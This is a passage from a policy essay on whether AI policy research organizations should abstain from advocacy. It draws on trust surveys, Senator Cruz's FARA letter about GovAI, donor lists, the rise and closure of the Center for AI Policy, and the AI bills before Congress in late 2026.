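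Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. In both parties, these people trusted scientists more than ordinary voters did. Among the Democrats surveyed, 96% at least partially trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of the Republicans. 44% of the Democrats trusted them completely, compared with 10% of the Republicans.

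In the same survey, 61% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans rated the National Academies "very trustworthy", compared with 41% and 8% for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The survey can't show whether politics explains the gap. AAAS had endorsed the 2017 March for Science, which Pielke describes as partisan in practice, but the two institutions differ in other ways, and Democrats also rated AAAS below the Academies.

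Furnas and colleagues also found support for the suspicion that groups that take sides cite evidence selectively. They compared papers on the minimum wage from the left-of-center Urban Institute and the right-of-center Employment Policies Institute. The Urban Institute cited several studies of how the policy distributes income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost only studies of its effects on jobs and labor supply. Of the 62 scientific papers they cited in total, they had only one in common. Someone who read only one side would miss much of the research, even if neither side misreported anything. It is therefore sensible for an aide to distrust a source with a known leaning.

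But Congress doesn't seem to turn to neutral sources instead. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) examined about 49,000 House and Senate committee documents from between 1998 and 2021. Committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones more when Republicans did, especially in the House. This pattern is consistent with officials welcoming sources that share their goals and discounting those that share the other side's, whereas the credibility argument assumes that officials discount any source with a goal.

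The study also supports the claim about access, because a think tank identified with one party gets fewer citations when that party loses. A think tank that both parties regard as neutral might avoid the drop, though it would also miss the extra attention that a party's allies get while it is in power. The study doesn't test whether avoiding advocacy would make a think tank seem neutral, because it sorts think tanks by ideology, and a left-leaning think tank may never lobby while a centrist one lobbies constantly.

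Policymakers' trust in a document may depend on what it cites as well as who wrote it. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) identified scientific papers that sources on both the left and the right had cited. Think tank documents that used such papers received about 37% more citations from other policy documents than comparable ones that didn't, and 65% more if the think tank was right of center. This is a correlation, and better researchers may simply choose better papers. In computer science, both sides cited the same paper only 20 to 25% as often as chance would predict, among the lowest rates of any field. AI researchers who want to be heard by both parties therefore have few shared sources to cite.

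### Senator Cruz and GovAI

On November 21, 2024, about two weeks after Republicans won control of the Senate, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. He asked the Justice Department for any registration documents and for its communications with GovAI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

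The occasion was a San Francisco conference on AI safety frameworks that GovAI was hosting with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz also listed GovAI's replies to US agencies' requests for comment and an appearance at the Senate's AI Insight Forum. He cited GovAI's own annual report when he wrote in the letter that its staff had "personally lobbied policymakers in Washington, D.C."

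The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) records that Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, and Markus Anderljung "met with policymakers in Washington, DC", but not what they discussed. They may have asked for a vote on a bill, which would be lobbying under US tax law, or explained a paper. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, used stronger language, describing GovAI as lobbying "federal lawmakers and bureaucrats".

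FARA covers much more than lobbying, so Cruz's legal argument didn't depend on the word "lobbied". The law's definition of political activities includes anything a person believes will, or intends to, influence US officials or any section of the public on adopting or changing US policy. A researcher who briefs an agency hoping it will write a better rule may therefore be engaging in political activity, even if they never mention a bill.

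FARA exempts scholastic, academic and scientific pursuits, but Cruz argued in a footnote that the exemption protects only those who do nothing else. He cited a 2023 Justice Department opinion which, by his account, advised that anyone who engages in any political activity loses the exemption. If that reading is right, the exemption is of little use to a policy research organization, since almost all of its work is meant to inform policy.

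The letter's case for a foreign principal was weaker. Political activity requires registration only when someone does it as the agent of a foreign principal. Cruz pointed to GovAI's British base, its mostly foreign directors, its research collaborations with the AI Safety Institute, and a US branch that he called a shell with a "virtual office". The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), understood him to be arguing that foreign interests effectively direct the US branch. The letter didn't identify any instruction from the British government, and an organization can work with a government institute without taking orders from it.

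A strictly neutral organization could do most of what Cruz listed, such as hosting a conference, answering an agency's request for comments and speaking at a Senate forum. So avoiding advocacy wouldn't have kept GovAI out of the letter. Cruz objected to GovAI's nationality and to the regulation he expected its work to encourage. He also wrote that it "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI.

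A clear public rule might still have helped GovAI answer the accusation, though it apparently had none. A meeting would also have been easier to defend if the annual report had described its subject. Neither step would probably have satisfied Cruz, but other senators' staff could have used the rule and the description to decide whether he was right.

### Donors

Officials can also distrust a research organization because of who funds it. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023. According to its annual report, its largest funder to date was Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and GovAI expected a new grant from it to cover most expenses for the next two years. GovAI wrote that it wanted a wider range of supporters to make it more resilient, and that it planned to hire a full-time fundraiser. Relying less on one funder would also make it more independent.

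CSET publishes a list of its donors, grouped by how much they gave. Only Open Philanthropy gave $10 million or more. Google's charitable arm and the Musk Foundation are among those that gave between $1 million and $10 million. Apple, Microsoft, the data company Scale AI and the defense contractor Leidos each gave between $15,000 and $199,999, and the chipmaker Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Several of these companies have a commercial interest in CSET's findings on AI chips and military technology.

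The list doesn't show that any donor changed a finding. CSET's policy requires staff to disclose outside interests and lets managers take them off projects, which deals with conflicts such as an analyst owning shares in a chip company. The policy does less about the subtler influence a large funder can have on a field by choosing which organizations grow and which questions they can afford to study. Even if every paper is honest, the research as a whole could lean toward the risks that the funder cares about most.

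Avoiding advocacy can't answer this objection, because it limits what researchers do with their findings, while donors may influence which findings they produce. It does stop donors from paying for lobbying through the organization. But a suspicious official may distrust the restraint itself. If the same foundation funds a think tank that analyzes AI licensing and an advocacy group that demands it, the official may see both as parts of one campaign and the think tank's neutrality as a tactic.

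More varied funding would do more to earn policymakers' trust. CSET's donors have competing interests, so it is hard to accuse CSET of working for any one of them, but some are companies that AI policy would regulate. GovAI relies on a single foundation, which avoids much of that conflict of interest but makes GovAI more vulnerable if officials distrust the foundation.

Organizations might also earn trust by publishing work that goes against their own interests. Beall and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people trusted communicators more when they seemed to be doing this. For CSET, it could mean recommending chip export controls that would reduce Nvidia's sales. For GovAI, it could mean publishing evidence that a risk its main funder worries about is smaller than people think. Officials can see whether an organization ever publishes such work even if they can't check its analysis.

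## What abstaining from advocacy costs

A research organization that stays out of advocacy may keep officials' trust and still find that nobody acts on its work. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), made this argument at greatest length in AI policy. CAIP was a small 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules. In 2025, as it ran out of money, he published *An Activist View of AI Governance*, seven posts arguing that the field had too many researchers and too few advocates. He thought that policy ideas had almost no chance against political opposition unless somebody promoted them, and that researchers were already producing more ideas than anyone was taking to Congress.

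### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe searched the websites of US organizations that favor some kind of AI governance, filled gaps from LinkedIn, and sorted their staff mostly by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups, and left out technical safety researchers, government employees and most professors. His total was the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to 1.

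He also left out his own 10 staff, because he expected them to need new jobs soon, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group that mostly studies trends in AI capabilities. The table shows how much those choices matter, and its last row is a hypothetical reclassification.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's own | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With CAIP's 10 staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
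| With Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With 30 of the researchers relabeled as advocates | 172.5 | 85.75 | 2.0 |

Neither omission changes the result much, but classifying staff by job title could. A think tank fellow who spends half the week briefing Senate staff would count as a researcher. Green-Lowe made a rough allowance for this. If every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as a professional, the ratio would still be almost 3 to 1.

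The public can't check the borderline cases because he didn't publish the list. He said some organizations prefer a low profile, in some cases to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Cruz, and offered to share the list privately with people who had a good reason to see it. Even so, he would have had to mislabel about 73 people, more than a third of his researchers, for the two groups to be equal in size. It is safe to conclude that researchers outnumbered advocates in early 2025, though the exact ratio is much less certain.

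### Does the central activity need the larger team?

A lopsided ratio isn't necessarily bad, but Green-Lowe argues that this one is, because advocacy is the "central" activity and research only supports it. He compares the field to a building crew. A crew of 1,000 can spare one worker to survey the land full-time, but a crew of two would be foolish to do so, because a survey is worth more when more carpenters can use it.

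Green-Lowe then ranks work by its distance from the goal of changing AI companies' incentives. Officials who make and enforce rules change those incentives directly. Advocates are one step away, people who draft bills are two, people who comment on proposals are three, and general theory is at least four. A paper on where to set a computation threshold, like the one in the hypothetical case of the unreported models, would be three steps away. He would have perhaps 10% or 20% of the field draft policies and most of the rest advocate for them.

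The weakness in the argument is that better research also makes each advocate more useful, just as more advocates make each researcher more useful. Many central activities need a larger supporting team. For example, surgeons do the central work in an operation, but a hospital employs far more nurses and technicians than surgeons.

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how to find the best ratio of researchers to advocates. Suppose a field's influence equals A^a × R^b, where A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and a and b measure how strongly influence responds to each. If a is 0.5, then 10% more advocates increase influence by about 5%. With a fixed total staff, moving someone from research to advocacy increases influence as long as a/A is greater than b/R. Influence is therefore highest when R/A equals b/a.

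| a (advocates) | b (researchers) | Best ratio of researchers to advocates | Gain from moving Green-Lowe's 258 people to that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 117% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | Less than 0.1% |

The field was wasting more than half of its potential influence if the first row is right, but its staffing was almost perfect if the last row is right. Nobody has measured a or b. In this model, Green-Lowe's conclusion that advocates should outnumber researchers holds only if a is larger than b, which Green-Lowe assumes in calling advocacy central but does not show.

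His better evidence comes from his meetings with congressional offices. In December 2024, at least five of them, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Helen Toner of CSET explained much the same gap to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. More research wouldn't have helped those offices, because they needed someone to tell them about the gap.

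But CSET could tell a congressional office what the law covers without breaking its rules, because that isn't advocacy. So part of the shortage Green-Lowe describes is a lack of people who brief officials. A research organization could help fix that part by spending less time on papers and more in congressional offices.

### Low profiles and candor

Green-Lowe also thinks that keeping a low profile reduces influence. Some organizations that worry about catastrophic risks present themselves as ordinary think tanks with broad interests. If officials believe this, he argues, they have little reason to call these organizations in an AI emergency, because Washington has thousands of other policy experts, many of them better connected, but if they don't believe it, the organization looks dishonest. A reader who replied to his first post added that advocates who stay quiet to get into important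 meetings may find that nobody listens when they speak up.

This is a good argument against disguise, but an organization can leave lobbying and campaigning to others without disguising anything. It can still say openly that it studies catastrophic risks and publish alarming findings.

Advocates also give up some candor. Green-Lowe wrote that a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than the mandatory audits CAIP proposed, if anyone could enact and enforce one. CAIP didn't push for a moratorium because congressional staff responded to the idea with "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting. A researcher who wasn't trying to pass a bill could have told the staff that audits were the second-best option.

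Defenders of the norm answer that organizations should specialize, so that researchers keep their credibility while groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) do the lobbying. Green-Lowe has used the same reasoning in CAIP's favor. He wrote that ARI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, were better placed to make progress on moderate bills, which left CAIP free to push for stronger ones.

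Specialization works only if somebody does the advocacy. Each research organization can have excellent reasons to abstain, but the field can still end up with nobody to speak for a useful bill. In 2024, members of Congress introduced the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. The bill was meant to make it harder for terrorists to order a bioweapon that AI had helped them design. According to Green-Lowe, CAIP was the only organization listed as endorsing it. No single think tank was to blame for that, and one that changed its rules to endorse every such bill would have become noticeably less neutral. A funder looking at the whole field could have fixed the problem with a smaller sacrifice by paying for one more advocacy group.

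### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP tried to fill that gap. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023, and most of them left soon after it hired its first professionals that winter. It reached its full size of ten only in January 2025. It did research as well as lobbying. In under two years it published 14 research papers, filed 13 comments and other documents with agencies, and held 406 meetings with congressional offices.

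CAIP's main product was a model bill, first published in April 2024. The bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and created a small government office with the power to block a release if an audit was inadequate. It also covered liability, monitoring of AI chips and emergency powers. CAIP rewrote the bill in 2025 to appeal more to Republicans, and the new version relied more on private auditors and less on a regulator.

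Congress never took up the model bill, but three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their own draft legislation. According to Green-Lowe, the edits gave a safety office more power, protected officials' financial independence, or moved new powers to an agency able to use them. None of the three bills passed, and CAIP didn't name the offices because that would have broken Washington's norms. This is decent evidence that an openly nonpartisan but opinionated group can get access, but much weaker evidence of impact. Williams (2025), a CAIP research fellow, concedes in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* that "we don't really know" how much difference the group made.

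CAIP also endorsed two congressional candidates who promised to promote AI safety. One of them, the Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to AI executives with questions that echoed CAIP's candidate survey. A 501(c)(4) may legally endorse candidates, but the experiments on *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden suggest that doing so endangers the credibility of a group with research ambitions more than anything else it could do.

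In 2024 several donors each gave the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) six-figure sums after half-hour video calls, but in 2025 its funding fell by more than half. It needed about $1.6 million a year, and by May it had about $150,000 left. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and others declined to fund it, and it closed later that year.

### Why the money ran out

CAIP was partly to blame for its failure. Williams reports that several people familiar with AI safety funding attributed it mainly to CAIP's own shortcomings, and Williams gave those shortcomings more weight after hearing from them. The most common criticism was that CAIP had hired too quickly, which left people in the wrong jobs and the team short of technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early.

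Funders were also afraid that advocacy could backfire. A clumsy campaign can turn a neutral issue into a partisan one or lock in a bad law, whereas a weak research grant usually just wastes money. The first group to raise AI risk with an office may also affect how that office sees every group that comes later. Williams found that few funders opposed advocacy altogether, but most would consider it only from groups with exceptional leaders and experienced staff.

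This fear had some basis. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included ideas that safety advocates supported, and President Trump revoked it on returning to office. Green-Lowe himself thought it careless to have pushed for an order that only one party backed. He concluded that advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties, and estimated that about four hours of training could stop most people from sounding partisan at work. That estimate seems optimistic. Williams had a stronger reply to the funders, which was that AI was going to become a political issue whether or not they paid for advocates.

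Green-Lowe argues that funders are biased toward research because so many of them used to be researchers. He reviewed the public biographies of staff at five major AI safety funders and counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and 5 political experts. The second figure is uncertain because only one person clearly qualified. The rest came from counting five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with slight experience as 15% each. His count shows that the funders had little political experience, but not that this led them to the wrong decision.

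The timing suggests that funders' bias toward research was not the main cause of CAIP's closure. Funders presumably favored research just as much in 2024, when CAIP could raise money in an afternoon. A change in CAIP's reputation, or in what donors thought politics could achieve after the 2024 election, better explains the sudden drop in funding. Both explanations fit what the funders told Green-Lowe. None gave him a specific criticism, but some said that politics no longer looked like an effective route to AI safety, and others had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good investment. Bias may still explain why so few other funders were available when the first ones left.

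The tax rules on gifts to lobbying groups narrowed the choice further, and money from the industry may have too. One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. The reader wasn't confident that this explained CAIP's trouble, and noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP.

Williams estimates that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. In an appendix, Williams describes looking through publicly listed grants "without fully running the math" and judging that less than 2% of the money went to direct advocacy, the kind of lobbying that 501(c)(4)s do. Because funders don't report every grant, Williams widened this to a range of 1% to 15%. Someone familiar with the field offered 2.5% as a best guess, which would be $20 million of a guessed $800 million in total annual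 spending.

The headline number is therefore one informed person's guess, and the top of the range is five times higher. The total also includes technical research, which is expensive, so the percentage doesn't compare policy research with policy advocacy. A footnote gives 5% to 15% for advocacy more broadly defined.

The 2026 post *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* compares more than $100 million of federal lobbying by the AI industry in 2025 with $310,000 by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which it calls the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4). This compares a whole industry with a single group, but the gap would probably still be huge if other AI safety groups were included. The post also counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made from its AI fund in 2025, but a reader pointed out that the search had missed several, including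 one to GovAI.

Advocacy is easier to fund now than it was at the time of Green-Lowe's count, and advocates have much more money. In October 2025 a commenter on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* believed that the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress on advanced AI, already had enough money for most of 2026. Public First Action alone has raised at least 50 times CAIP's annual budget.

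### Organizations that research and lobby

Although CAIP closed, other organizations have managed to combine research with lobbying. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes research and has its own 501(c)(4). In March 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. That October, its president, Max Tegmark, took part in one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums. Senators had invited him even though the institute had campaigned publicly for something close to the proposal that ended CAIP's meetings. The institute could also risk annoying funders because it had received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

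The Secure AI Project develops policy and lobbies for it in state legislatures. It co-sponsored California's SB 53 and worked closely with the New York legislators behind the RAISE Act. Both bills became law, and both require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Few research organizations have results this concrete. But the project does more drafting than research, and it chose bills that had a realistic chance of passing.

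ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, so lawmakers do meet groups with strong and unwelcome opinions. These examples can't show how much access organizations lose by advocating, because organizations publicize the meetings they get and rarely mention the ones they were refused. A meeting also doesn't prove trust, since a senator may invite an advocate to hear one side of an argument and a neutral expert to find out who is right.

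### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Green-Lowe expected Congress to act suddenly, after some shock, and wanted a plan and a set of relationships ready by then. Events in 2026 largely matched that expectation. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the debate in Washington shifted remarkably after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, on July 23. CAIP used to see most of the relevant staff about once a quarter. At that rate, a group that began building relationships in June might have managed one meeting per office before the bill appeared.

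AI bills have taken longer to pass than to write. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three major proposals that existed by December 4.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
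| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organizations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They look a lot like CAIP's model bill, which was barely within what Congress would discuss in 2025. The idea reached Congress despite CAIP's closure. CAIP's 406 meetings may have helped, or it might have arrived anyway once Mythos had frightened people.

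Delay can do harm here that it doesn't do in most policy areas. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in June 2027, companies would face few of its requirements until December 2028, several generations of models later. An organization that waits for better evidence before supporting any of the three is also making a choice about how those generations are regulated. But a hurried bill could require the wrong kind of testing for years, and careful research would be most useful in preventing that.

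Other organizations are already trying to shape AI law. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. A spokesperson said in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) that the bill would require testing, public transparency, independent evaluation and strong security. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Build American AI, a 501(c)(4), advocates for the lighter federal rules that OpenAI and the investment firm a16z prefer, according to Transformer.

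Groups outside the industry have mostly commented on earlier versions. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems, and the Alliance for a Better Future praised the original FRONTIER Act in statements published by Capitol Releases. ArcaMax reported that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI had praised the June draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed its provision overriding state laws. Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought overriding state laws made it harmful on balance. None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws, but it is impossible to say whether Bullock's article, the lobbying or the November elections had the most to do with that.

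The three proposals still differ on whether government staff or independent organizations should test models. A think tank that abstains from advocacy could compare the two arrangements, but it couldn't send a committee replacement text for a weak clause and ask for its adoption, as CAIP did successfully three times. Anthropic can make such requests and has already written a whole bill.
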